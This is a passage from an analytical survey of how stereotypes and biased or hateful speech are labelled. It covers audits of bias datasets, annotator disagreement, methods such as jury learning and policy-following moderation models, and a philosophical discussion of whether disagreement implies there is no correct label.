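A sentence's grammatical form can also make it unclear whether to label it a stereotype. "Why do Finns hate small talk?" assumes a generalisation without stating it. "Finns aren't rude" denies a generalisation but may remind readers of it. Xu and colleagues searched for sentences about humans in several such forms and had GPT-5.1 label them. The model found a stereotype in 82% of the denials and contrasts but 25% of the questions. These percentages partly reflect the instructions, which count a rhetorical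 question only if it clearly presupposes a claim about humans. An annotator with a different rule for questions would label the same sentences differently.

### The faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two of the best-known collections of labelled stereotypes, leave such decisions open. American crowdworkers wrote the sentences, and researchers use them to test language models. Each item pairs a stereotype with an alternative, and a model counts as biased if it consistently assigns higher probability to the stereotypes. StereoSet covers gender, profession, race and religion. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 sentence pairs covering nine kinds of bias, and the sentences in a pair are supposed to differ only in the group they mention.

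In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues audited both datasets and two others about gender and occupations. They distinguished faults in the concept, where an item's intended stereotype is unclear, from faults in the execution, where the sentences fail to capture that stereotype. The table illustrates six of their categories.

| Fault | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
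| The item contains no meaningful stereotype | Concept | "The musician was very creative" (labelled a stereotype) |
| The "anti-stereotype" doesn't contradict the stereotype | Concept | "A black man got suspended for fighting" (labelled an anti-stereotype) |
| The item is simply a true description | Concept | "Finland has long winters" |
| A name stands in for a group | Execution | "Wong Chang drank a lot of alcohol on the weekend" |
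| More than the group changes between sentences | Execution | "The Finn was late" and "The Greek was early" |
| The groups aren't comparable | Execution | "The Muslim was rude" and "The Swede was rude" |

The examples about the musician, the fighting and Wong Chang are real items quoted in *Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (Liu, 2024). The other three are invented.

Blodgett and colleagues found that the share of tests with none of the faults ranged from 0% to 58% across the four datasets. The CrowS-Pairs team later posted a warning that the dataset is not a good indicator of social bias in language models. Some faults, such as a pair that changes two things at once, are faults under any definition of a stereotype, but the audit also relied on judgment. Whether "The musician was very creative" contains a meaningful stereotype depends on whether a stereotype has to be harmful, so an auditor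 with a broader definition would find fewer faults of this kind.

Faulty labels in tests can carry over into detectors trained on them. Liu used 2,976 sentences from the two datasets to train models that score how stereotypical a text is. He did not reuse the original labels, because some "anti-stereotypes" were more stereotypical than "stereotypes" elsewhere in the same dataset. For instance, the sentence about the suspended man still associates a Black man with violence, while the one about the creative musician conveys little about musicians.

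*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, a 2025 survey, adds that StereoSet includes some stereotypes that people could consider neutral or positive, such as "Asians are good at math". A model that prefers such a sentence gets the same penalty as one that prefers an insult. StereoSet also covers some categories much more thoroughly than others, so a model can improve its overall score while remaining biased about religion or gender.

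### Stereotypes that people know in one place but not another

Jha and colleagues built the SeeGULL dataset without assuming that an association either is a stereotype or isn't. They had language models suggest pairs of a nationality and a trait, such as "Italian" and "gangsters". For each pair, they asked three people living in the relevant region whether it matched a common opinion there. They used 89 annotators in 16 countries.

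At least one annotator recognised 7,750 of the pairs as stereotypes, but all three recognised only 1,171 (15%) of these. The researchers published every individual label instead of a majority vote, so users can choose how many annotators must agree. Lowering the requirement from three annotators to one makes the list more than six times as long, but it then extends beyond widely known stereotypes to include many that most annotators didn't recognise.

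Jha and colleagues also asked people from the same regions who lived in North America about the most distinctive pairs. The table lists some of these pairs and shows how many of the three annotators in each place recognised each one.

| Association | Living in the region | Living in North America |
|---|---|---|
| Italians are gangsters | 3 | 3 |
| Greeks are proud | 3 | 3 |
| Nigerians are scammers | 2 | 3 |
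| Japanese people are greedy | 2 | 0 |
| Iranians are cruel | 2 | 0 |
| Colombians are poor | 1 | 3 |
| Nepalese people are mountaineers | 0 | 2 |
| Indians smell bad | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows a weakness in hiring annotators from the country a post is about. People who have moved abroad may hear insults that people at home never encounter. A detector trained only on labels from South Asia could therefore miss an insult that Indian immigrants in America know well.

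Single rows are weak evidence, though, because panels of three people can easily differ by chance, more easily than the panels of five in the five-country study. A gap of 0 to 3 is less likely to be chance, but among thousands of pairs some gaps that large would occur by chance.

SeeGULL gives a trait the same offensiveness score for every nationality. Three annotators in North America rated each trait from −1 (not offensive) to 4 (extremely offensive) without knowing which group it would apply to. "Gangsters" scored 4 and "rich" scored −1. If the researchers extended this method to religious groups, "rich" would score −1 for Jews as well as for Norwegians, although only the association with Jews has served to justify persecution. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset leaves out this kind of context.

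*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of work beyond English, with stereotypes from 37 regions in 16 languages and templates that let researchers substitute other groups. According to *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026), *SHADES* has 304 stereotypes, and human annotators recorded the languages and regions where each one is valid. A user can therefore treat "Finns hate small talk" as a stereotype in one country and an unfamiliar claim in another.

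Mitchell and colleagues found that language models differed significantly across languages in how they recognised and reproduced stereotypes. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews SHADES and similar datasets, including a 20-language version of SeeGULL, and reports no single pattern. A developer therefore can't measure a model's performance in English and apply a standard correction for other languages.

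### Did later datasets fix the faults?

The newer datasets fixed some of the faults in the concept. SeeGULL and SHADES record whether people recognise an association, and both allow the answer to differ between places. Building good sentence pairs is still difficult. *The Missing Minimal Pair* gives the example "Working women can't be good mothers". Replacing "women" with "men" also requires replacing "mothers" with "fathers", so the two sentences differ in more than the group. Removing such items, along with others whose word order didn't suit the method, left 194 of the 304 stereotypes in English and only 158 in Chinese.

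Translation creates another problem, because a faithful translation may express an idea that nobody has in the new language. *From Language to Country to Valence* avoids this by using 12,000 items from Reddit posts originally written in English, Spanish, French and German, and translating only the search terms used to find them. It analyses positive and negative gender stereotypes separately instead of combining them into one score. But because the posts differ between languages, a gap between a model's German and Spanish results could come from the posts rather than the languages. The paper acknowledges this limitation and doesn't claim to isolate the effect of language.

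Adding languages doesn't necessarily add points of view. *StereoTales* (2026) tests 23 language models with prompts in 10 languages, translated by hand and adapted to local cultures. The human ratings of the resulting associations come from 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each association has about eight ratings, so the averages are more stable than they would be with three raters, but for all 10 languages they reflect only the judgments of people in the UK.

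### How far annotators agree

A New Zealand study, *Challenges in Annotating Datasets to Quantify Bias in Under-represented Society* (Yogarajan, Dobbie and colleagues, 2023), found little agreement even among three similar annotators. All three were men aged 20 to 40 with at least a master's degree, and one was Māori. GPT-2, an early language model, completed sentences about Māori, Pacific and white New Zealanders, and the annotators labelled the "regard" each text showed for the group as positive, negative, neutral or unclear.

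The three annotators gave the same label to 96 of 285 texts, or 34%. Requiring all three to agree is a strict test, but average agreement between two annotators was also low, at between 34% and 56%, depending on how the labels split on the other texts.

Of the 41 texts that all three annotators labelled negative, 25 connected the person with crime. The annotators disagreed about some texts that had both positive and negative content. One described a Pākehā (a white New Zealander) as "very nice", then mentioned that the family had been in contact with the police since "the incident". An annotator could base the label on the compliment, the hint of trouble or neither.

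Yogarajan and colleagues conclude that personal definitions of bias can differ even within a fairly uniform group. That is plausible, but the annotators had only a short definition with two examples, and GPT-2 often wrote incoherent text, so some of their disagreement may have come from confusion about what a text meant. The study's agreement figure also measures agreement about regard, not stereotypes, which the researchers asked about in a separate question. A text can show high regard for a group while stereotyping it.

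Annotators may find it easier to compare sentences than to decide where stereotyping begins. Liu showed two annotators sets of four sentences and asked them to choose the most and least stereotypical in each. He converted their choices into scores from −1 to 1. The two annotators' scores correlated at 0.90, although Liu notes annotators may still disagree about individual sentences. When he instead randomly split all the choices in half, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.73 on average, probably because each half contained fewer comparisons per sentence.

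The high correlation doesn't remove the disagreement about definitions. Two people can rank sentences in the same order even if one calls half of them stereotypes and the other calls only a tenth stereotypes. A platform that wants to remove stereotypes would still have to choose a cut-off in the ranking.

### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Xu and colleagues report much higher agreement between language models. They collected posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and asked GPT-5.1 whether sentences about humans asserted a stereotype. They compared its answers with those of Gemini 3 Pro and, on 280 items, with those of three students. The table gives the percentage of matching answers, followed by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

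| Question | Between students | GPT-5.1 and the students' majority | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence assert a stereotype? | 90.2%, 0.60 | 90.0%, 0.63 | 90.2%, 0.80 |
| Which dimension does it concern? | 75.3%, 0.64 | 75.6%, 0.67 | 78.7%, 0.71 |
| Is it positive, negative or neutral? | 80.4%, 0.66 | 88.2%, 0.80 | 83.0%, 0.74 |

On the first question, the pair of models and the pair of students each gave the same answer 90.2% of the time. The models' kappa was higher, at 0.80 against the students' 0.60, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which its formula puts at about 75% for the students and 50% for the models. The students' sample contained mostly stereotypes, with only 50 sentences that GPT-5.1 had judged free of them, so even careless students would often have agreed. The models' sample must have been more balanced. The higher kappa therefore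 doesn't show that models agree about stereotypes more often than people do.

Even if the models did agree with each other more often than human annotators do, that wouldn't show they were right. Both models received the same instructions, which settle many of the decisions that divide human annotators. Their agreement shows that they can apply these instructions similarly, but not that the instructions define stereotypes well. Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes, as when all eight models in the antisemitism study wrongly flagged a baseball player's nickname.

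The definition of a stereotype has a large effect on Xu and colleagues' results. GPT-5.1 found 10,943 stereotypes, including neutral ones such as the statement that humans have debated consciousness for millennia. At most 43% were negative, based on the published breakdown, so a researcher who thinks stereotypes must be negative would reject more than half of the labels, however closely the two models agreed on them.

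Comparing the models with people provides better evidence, since GPT-5.1 matched the students' majority about as well as the students matched one another. But the students used the same instructions as the models, so the comparison tests how well GPT-5.1 follows those instructions, not whether the instructions are right. All the sentences were also about humans in general, so nobody had to make one of the hardest decisions, which is whether a belief about a group such as Finns or Māori is common in a particular country.

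### Annotators' own stereotypes

Annotators bring their own stereotypes to labelling. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (2023), the published version of the 2021 paper, Davani, Atari and colleagues tested whether these stereotypes affect hate speech labels. They asked 857 American adults to rate eight groups, including women, immigrants, Jews and liberals, for warmth and competence on an eight-point scale. Each participant then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. The researchers chose posts on which trained annotators had disagreed.

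For each extra point of competence that participants gave a group, they labelled 3.0% more of the posts about it as hate speech. This adds up to about 23% between the lowest and highest ratings. Warmth ratings made no significant difference. Davani and colleagues suggest that people are quicker to protect groups they respect and tend to ignore attacks on groups they consider incompetent. The study shows an association, not a cause, and it measured competence with a single question about intelligence. The effect may also be smaller for ordinary posts, which are less ambiguous.

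Participants also disagreed more with one another about groups they considered less competent. The paper reports that the odds of disagreement rose by 25.2% for each one-point drop in perceived competence, but its coefficient of −0.29 implies a rise of about 34%. The 25.2% is how much the odds fell for each one-point increase. A more serious problem is that the printed formula for disagreement counts the people with whom a participant agreed. This is probably a slip in the text, but if the researchers used the formula as printed, participants disagreed less about groups they considered less competent.

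Trained annotators showed a different pattern. The posts came from the Gab Hate Corpus, for which 18 research assistants labelled 27,665 posts. Davani and colleagues couldn't ask the assistants about their stereotypes, so they measured how closely each group's name is associated with words for warmth and competence in Wikipedia articles. The assistants disagreed less about posts that mentioned groups more strongly associated with competence, and were less likely to label those posts as hate speech.

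Training is one possible explanation, because the research assistants had learned how hate speech affects marginalised groups. They were also mostly young, educated and liberal. The posts differed too, since the set of 56 covered eight groups equally, while the full corpus may contain more hatred of groups that people consider incompetent. The comparison can't show whether training removes the influence of stereotypes, reverses it or has no effect on it.

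The researchers then trained three types of classifier on the corpus. All three flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups that the Wikipedia text associates less with warmth and competence. One type, based on the language model BERT, flagged every harmless test post that contained the word "bisexual" but only 3% of those that contained "Buddhist". Two types also missed more hate speech when posts mentioned groups that the text associates less with competence, but the third missed less.

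These classifiers were poor by current standards, with F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.48, and tests from 2026 suggest that naming a group now causes fewer false positives. But even a newer classifier that matched its training labels perfectly would still reproduce any tendency among the annotators to overlook attacks on groups they hold in low esteem.

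## How can a system handle labels on which people disagree?

A system can either learn the range of people's opinions or apply one stated rule and treat labels that conflict with it as mistakes. In both cases, somebody has to decide whose views count and how much, and what happens to a post when people disagree.

### Asking for opinions or applying a rule

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call these approaches descriptive and prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, people say what they think, as in a survey. This suits a researcher who wants to know which posts divide people, or a company that wants to predict how users will react to its decisions. In prescriptive annotation, people apply a detailed rule regardless of their own opinions. This suits a platform that wants its detector to follow its content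 policy.

Under prescriptive annotation, disagreement shows that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap, and the platform can correct either. Under descriptive annotation, disagreement may come from a real difference of opinion or from an annotator's mistake, and the platform can't tell which from the labels alone.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much instructions affect agreement by having three groups of 20 people label 200 tweets. One group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and had a kappa of 0.20. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether the tweets met the criteria for hate speech, and had a kappa of 0.78. The third group answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition, and its kappa was 0.15.

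The short definition evidently did not increase agreement. Many hate speech datasets use definitions about as short, so their labels may be mostly personal opinions, even though annotators seemed to be asked to apply a rule. Röttger and colleagues consider such datasets worse than ones designed either to survey opinions or to apply a rule, because they do neither well.

Removing dissenting annotators or their labels is one way to raise agreement scores, and *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, argues that high scores require it. But the experiment raised agreement by changing the instructions, without removing any annotators. The dissenters still lost their influence, because whoever wrote the guidelines had settled the disputed cases in advance.

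### One post and two communities

Suppose 80% of community A and 30% of community B call a post harmful, and a platform flags posts that more than half of its annotators call harmful. If A supplies 20% of the annotators, the pooled share is:

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%

The post stays up. If the platform gives the two communities equal weight, the share is:

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%

The platform now flags the post, although nobody has changed their mind. The result flips when A's weight passes 40%.

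The choice of weighting is a moral one that no statistic can settle. If A makes up 20% of the platform's users, the first calculation gives every user equal weight. The second gives the two communities equal weight, so each annotator from A counts four times as much as one from B. The platform might defend this if the post attacks A, because A's members would bear the harm. But if the post criticises A's leaders or beliefs, the extra weight helps A suppress criticism of itself. The choice is still a moral one when a company makes it by accident because its contractor found it easier to recruit people from B.

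The outcome also depends on which annotators happen to be drawn, as it did for the five-person panels in the comparison of countries. A majority of five randomly drawn annotators would flag the post about 32% of the time if the pool is 20% A, and about 59% of the time if it is half A.

### Five methods

The table compares five ways to handle this post, assuming that every model works perfectly and that A supplied 20% of the annotators.

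| Method | Input | Steps | Output for this post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Posts with one combined label each | Train a classifier to predict that label | "Not harmful" |
| Training on the spread of labels | Posts with the share of annotators who chose each label | Train a classifier to predict the shares | "40% harmful" |
| Separate predictions | Posts with each annotator's own label | Train a model with one output per annotator, then count the predicted votes | Votes to flag from 80% of A's annotators and 30% of B's |
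| Jury learning | Individual labels, facts about the annotators, and a chosen jury | Predict each annotator's label, draw many juries and take the median result | "Harmful", if A and B have equal seats |
| Policy-following model | A written policy and the post | Work out how the policy applies to the post | Whatever the policy implies |

Majority voting discards the minority's view before training starts. It can also produce contradictory labels. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe two sentences that contain the same phrase but go to different annotators. If most of the first group finds the phrase offensive and most of the second does not, the classifier has to learn from conflicting labels, even if every annotator was consistent.

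Training on the spread of labels preserves how large the minority was but not who was in it. The output would also be 40% in the very different case of a post that 40% of each community found harmful. The figure depends on who was in the annotator pool, and a platform can't reweight it afterwards without knowing who gave which label.

Predicting each annotator's label separately preserves this information. Davani and colleagues built a model that processes the text once for all annotators but has a separate output for each. They tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, whose annotators labelled about 4,800 posts each on average, and on six tasks about recognising emotions. It predicted majority labels as well as or better than a model trained on them directly. The spread of the predicted votes also matched human disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence, so a platform could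 use that spread to select posts for manual review. But Davani and colleagues still took a majority vote over the predictions to get a single label, so their method doesn't settle how much weight each annotator should have.

A system can use fewer resources by grouping annotators who tend to agree and modeling each group instead of each annotator. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this outperformed both majority vote and a separate model for each annotator. These groups may not correspond to any community, and the platform must still decide whether a group of five annotators should count as much as a group of fifty.

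### The border between hateful and offensive

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026), a reanalysis of the HateXplain dataset, is less encouraging about separate predictions. In HateXplain, which is widely used, three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. For 405 (42.6%) of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

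Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators draw the line between offence and hatred in different places. Annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions, and 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for a borderline post had highlighted mostly the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation for their disagreement, although even a careless annotator would probably highlight the slur in a short post with only one.

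They then trained three versions of BERT, an older language model, and compared the models' answers with the majority label.

| Training method | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Gap in points | Average confidence when wrong about border posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.1% | 57.9% | 22.2 | 0.71 |
| Spread of labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Separate predictions, averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 28.1 | 0.50 |

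Accuracy was more than 22 points lower on disputed posts, and using separate predictions widened the gap to 28 points. The one clear advantage of separate predictions was lower confidence in wrong answers, which would help a platform decide which posts to send to a person.

Muhumuza and colleagues take these results as evidence that better training cannot repair labels that were unreliable from the start. However, the accuracy figures come from a harsh test, which counts the majority view of three people as correct. Suppose 60% of people would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. A panel of three splits two to one for "hateful" with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432 and for "offensive" with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.288, so "hateful" wins 60% of split panels. Even a model given these exact percentages could do no better than always answer "hateful", which would be correct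 for about 60% of posts with split panels. An accuracy of 58% may not be far below what is possible.

This doesn't explain why separate predictions did worse than the other methods on the same posts. A shortage of data is one likely reason. The model had outputs for 106 annotators, and some of them had labelled as few as 50 of the training posts. That is far fewer than the average annotator of the Gab Hate Corpus labelled. Muhumuza and colleagues also averaged all the outputs, which can hide a minority view that the model has learned. They did not test jury learning because HateXplain contains no information about its annotators' backgrounds.

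They recommend replacing the three labels with a scale of harm, for instance from 1 to 5. A scale would record how serious each annotator thinks a post is, but the platform would still need a cut-off, as with rankings of stereotypes.

### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, make the choice of weights explicit. The operator chooses a jury, usually of 12 people, by specifying the characteristics of the person in each seat. The system then handles a post in four steps:

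1. It predicts how every annotator in the dataset would rate the post, based on the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups the annotator belongs to.
2. It fills the jury at random with annotators who fit the specified seats.
3. It combines the jurors' predicted ratings into one result, by averaging scores or counting votes.
4. It repeats the draw, 100 times in the study, and returns the median jury's result.

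The operator also learns how often the other juries reached a different verdict, and the smallest change to the seats that would reverse the result. With six seats each for A and B in the example, an average of 6.6 of the 12 jurors would vote to flag the post. The verdict is "harmful", but only about 53% of juries would have a majority for flagging it, while 25% would tie and the rest would let it stay.

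Gordon and colleagues trained their jury learning system on 107,620 comments that 17,280 Americans had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that predicts the same rating for every annotator. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modeling individuals. The system's errors also differed less between groups. The standard classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, while jury learning's errors were 0.65 and 0.62.

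The researchers asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times as many non-White members as juries with the dataset's mix of annotators would have had, and using them changed an average of 13.6% of decisions. But the researchers measured this change against a standard classifier, which differs from jury learning in more than the choice of people, so some decisions might have changed even if the juries had matched the dataset's mix exactly. The comments whose verdicts changed were also more disputed than the rest, as one would expect of comments close to the cut-off.

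An operator can choose jurors only by traits the dataset records. For the post about the Jewish accountant, an operator might want Jewish jurors, but the dataset is described as recording whether religion was important to annotators, not which religion they followed. Collecting such details would make better juries possible but would increase the risk to annotators' privacy.

Gordon and colleagues also let the jury vary with the subject, for example by adding women when a post is about women. The operator must then decide which group a post concerns before anyone votes. A post about Muslim attitudes to gay people could call for Muslim jurors, gay jurors or both, and the choice may determine the verdict. The method can't prevent an operator from leaving out a group whose votes would be inconvenient.

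The comparison with a courtroom is loose. Real jurors hear evidence, argue and sometimes change their minds, whereas the system predicts the votes of people who have never seen the post. It can estimate their first reactions, but not what they would conclude after hearing from someone the post had hurt.

### Models that follow a written policy

A system can apply a policy it is given instead of counting annotators' votes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models that work this way and return their reasoning with each verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that operators supply their own categories, definitions and thresholds.

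This is prescriptive annotation with a model in place of the annotators. In the example, the operator could write a rule that matches A's view of the post or B's, and the model would try to apply it. Human judgments still play a part, because OpenAI based these models on an internal tool that it trained by rewarding agreement with experts' decisions.

The models make many mistakes. In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI tested them on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under all of them. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%. This strict scoring makes the models look less accurate than they are on each policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score about the same if its errors were independent. OpenAI acknowledges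 that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. It also warns that the models' reasoning may misstate the policy, so an explanation based on it could mislead a user whose post was removed.

More detailed policies help, but they leave room for disagreement. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, gave several models the policy of the social network Bluesky and tested them on 4,000 posts. Adding detailed rules to the short definitions roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25% on a random sample of 1,000 posts. Only 2.7% of that sample was harmful, so the scores depend on about 27 harmful posts. The added rules also came from a contractor's system that handles categories such as pornography and self-harm. Bluesky's moderators judge intolerance themselves, using rules that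 are not public, so the gain is little evidence of whether detailed rules help models identify prejudice.

Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, tended to cite different parts of the policy when they reached different verdicts. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. Annotators who disagree about a post could likewise cite different parts of the policy. A policy can prevent this only if it specifies which passage takes priority.

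Some models are also hard to steer. Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and supplying the full policy did not close the gap. In *Alignment Inertia* (2026), Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei asked two small, older models to judge 500 posts without a policy, then gave them a more lenient or a stricter one. The models changed 48% to 73% of the decisions the researchers counted as conflicting with the new hate speech policy.

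That result probably overstates how often the models failed to apply a new policy. The researchers treated every original decision to remove a post as conflicting with the lenient policy, and every original decision to allow one as conflicting with the strict policy. But the lenient policy still bans explicit dehumanisation, and the strict one still permits harmless posts. A model that kept its original decision was therefore sometimes applying the new policy correctly.

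Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, try to fill gaps in a policy with labelled examples. Their method leaves the policy and the model unchanged. A second model analyzes the first model's mistakes on 240 to 480 examples and writes a short list of extra rules that puts exceptions before violations. Each rule also specifies when it doesn't apply. The system tracks which mistakes each rule corrects or causes, then revises or deletes rules that do more harm than good.

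On three datasets, including HateXplain, the extra rules raised the average F1 across categories by 4.2 to 11.1 points. They also reduced false positives on posts about protected groups by up to 24.1 points. People can read and challenge these rules, unlike a classifier's internal settings. But each training example has a single label that counts as correct, so on a disputed post the extra rules will favour the side whose label went into the data, and they may look like a neutral clarification of the policy.

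### Predicting how people will differ

Separate predictions and jury learning both depend on how well a model can predict how a particular person would label a post. A person's earlier labels have generally predicted this better than their background, as in the studies of annotators' demographics.

The model that Cai and Zafarani trained on combinations of annotators' traits was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best earlier method. GPT-5, which received no training on the five-country labels, did about six points worse than their model. The annotators' traits formed more than 60,000 combinations, but accuracy stopped improving after about 50.

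Cai and Zafarani doubt whether their model captures culture at all. They used a version of it to predict how a woman or a man would rate the phrase "These disgusting females", then repeated the test with "males". If the model had learned how groups react to insults, it should have predicted that each sex would be more sensitive to the insult against itself. Instead, it predicted higher scores for women in both cases. Women may give higher ratings in general, so the test doesn't settle whether the model captures culture.

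How people differ also depends on the text. *Not Just Who or What* (Hoeken, Alaçam and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 judgments by 48 annotators on whether a word was hateful in a given sentence. It used Cramér's V to measure how strongly various factors were related to an annotator's disagreement with the majority. V was 0.14 for the annotator's identity, 0.07 for the kind of trait the word referred to, such as appearance or profession, and 0.29 for the combination of the two. The researchers take this as evidence that disagreement depends on who is judging what.

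The conclusion is plausible, but the figure overstates the effect. V tends to rise with the number of categories, and 48 annotators and 13 kinds of trait give up to 624 combinations. With 12,000 judgments, chance alone would produce a V of about 0.23. The combination still has an effect beyond chance, but a much smaller one than comparing 0.29 with 0.14 suggests.

Hoeken and colleagues also found that their models made people seem more alike than they are. Agreement among the real annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, but even in the model that came closest to this, agreement among the simulated annotators was about 0.72. Telling the models who the annotator was raised accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. A platform that relied on such predictions would underestimate how many of its decisions people dispute.

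*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the broadest comparison of methods, a competition in which fifteen teams predicted the spread of labels, individual annotators' labels or both. The winning team gave a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, which greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team used a smaller model, which did predict better when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. The three best teams all predicted individual labels first and calculated the spread from those.

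The systems' success varied with the dataset. In a dataset about irony with 506 annotators and nine languages, always guessing the most common label was wrong 31.6% of the time, and the winning system was wrong 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than this guess. Predictions were much more accurate for a dataset in which the same four people had judged every item and explained their answers. The best system's average error on that dataset was 8% of the rating scale, compared with 36% for the guess.

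None of the four datasets in the competition concerned hate speech, though the 2023 edition had included some that did. The teams also predicted labels only for annotators whose earlier labels had been used to train their systems. A platform would often need to predict the views of people who have never labelled anything, such as members of a community that its annotators don't include.

### Turning predictions into one decision

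Even if a platform could predict everyone's opinion perfectly, it would still have to decide whether to keep or remove the post. Davani and colleagues and Muhumuza and colleagues suggest sending disputed posts to human reviewers. This could be a lot of work, since annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the posts in HateXplain's training set, although ordinary posts are less contentious. It also moves the problem to the reviewer. A reviewer who follows a written policy applies its author's choice, and one who relies on personal judgment may belong to A or to B.

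The platform can sometimes avoid a single verdict by adding a warning or letting users set their own filters, as some disabled users prefer. It cannot do so for a post that must either stay up for everyone or come down. Gordon and colleagues warn that a platform could then use a simulated jury to escape blame for the decision, even though the platform chose the jurors and the posts they judged.

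## Does disagreement show that there is no correct label?

Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no correct label. It would be evidence of this if people still disagreed after they shared a definition, knew the same facts and read carefully, but annotation studies have mostly tested these conditions one at a time.

Some researchers treat the question as settled. Röttger and colleagues write of hate speech that "there is no single objective truth", and Muhumuza and colleagues write that whether a post is hateful or merely offensive "is not an objective fact". Both refer to the way people's judgments vary. An argument from that variation to the absence of a correct label could run as follows:

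1. Communities differ persistently over which posts are biased.
2. The best explanation is that no fact settles the matter.
3. Therefore, no label is correct.

The first premise has some support, although people within a country differ much more than countries do. The second is harder to defend.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

The philosopher J. L. Mackie published the best-known version of this argument in 1977, about morality in general. He observed that moral codes vary between societies, periods and classes. Scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disputes to inadequate evidence, whereas he thought moral differences more often reflect people's ways of life. Richard Joyce, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory*, explains Mackie's example of two cultures that disagree about monogamy. The more likely explanation is that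 monogamy developed in only one of them and people came to approve of what they were used to, rather than that one culture had better access to the moral facts about marriage.

The same explanation could apply to "It's amazing how positive you are!", which disabled Americans rated as much more ableist than disabled Indians did. Perhaps the Americans had learned from disability activists to reject pity, while the Indians lived among people who express goodwill through praise and charity. In that case, the ratings could differ without either group having noticed a fact that the other missed.

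Mackie concluded that there are no moral facts and that every claim that something is morally wrong is false. On this view, "wrongfully biased" is a false description of every post, including "All people with disabilities are defective", so the two sides' labels are not equally good. This goes further than many people who appeal to disagreement would like.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out a gap in Mackie's argument. Even if people's ways of life explain their moral beliefs, moral facts may still exist. A belief that slavery is wrong may come from someone's upbringing and still be true. Mackie's explanation shows at most that variation in moral codes does not support the idea that moral facts exist.

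A stronger version of the argument needs another premise, such as the philosopher David Wiggins's idea that people in favourable conditions would come to agree on what is true. Disagreement would then count against the existence of moral facts if it persisted among well-informed, careful and unprejudiced people. Philosophers call this radical disagreement, and they dispute whether any real examples exist. John Doris and colleagues tentatively suggest that the disagreement between white Americans in the South and North over violent responses to insults may be one.

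### The standard replies

One reply is that people who seem to disagree may be applying the same principle in different circumstances. An English speaker who objects to "handicapped" and a French official who uses the equivalent word could both believe it is wrong to demean disabled people. They differ because the words carry different associations in the two languages.

Defenders of moral facts also reply that ignorance, self-interest and prejudice distort people's judgments. This reply suits bias particularly well, because a prejudiced annotator may fail to recognise prejudice in a post. In the American study of anti-Black posts, people with more racist beliefs found the posts less offensive, and a defender could treat their ratings as mistakes. But each side in a dispute can accuse the other of prejudice, so the reply needs independent evidence of who is prejudiced.

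A third reply is that some questions have no correct answer but others do. Perhaps nothing settles whether the compliment to the Jewish accountant is biased, but "Don't rent to Catholics" clearly is. According to the encyclopedia entry, this reply faces a difficulty in ethics generally, because the fiercest disputes are often about questions that don't seem vague.

The argument may also apply too widely. Röttger and colleagues note that annotators disagree even about parts of speech. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another, even as researchers collected more ratings. Few people would conclude that no sentence ever follows from another. Philosophers also disagree persistently about whether moral facts exist, so anyone who infers from persistent disagreement that there is no fact of the matter would have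 to conclude that there is no fact about whether moral facts exist.

### Four other explanations for disagreement

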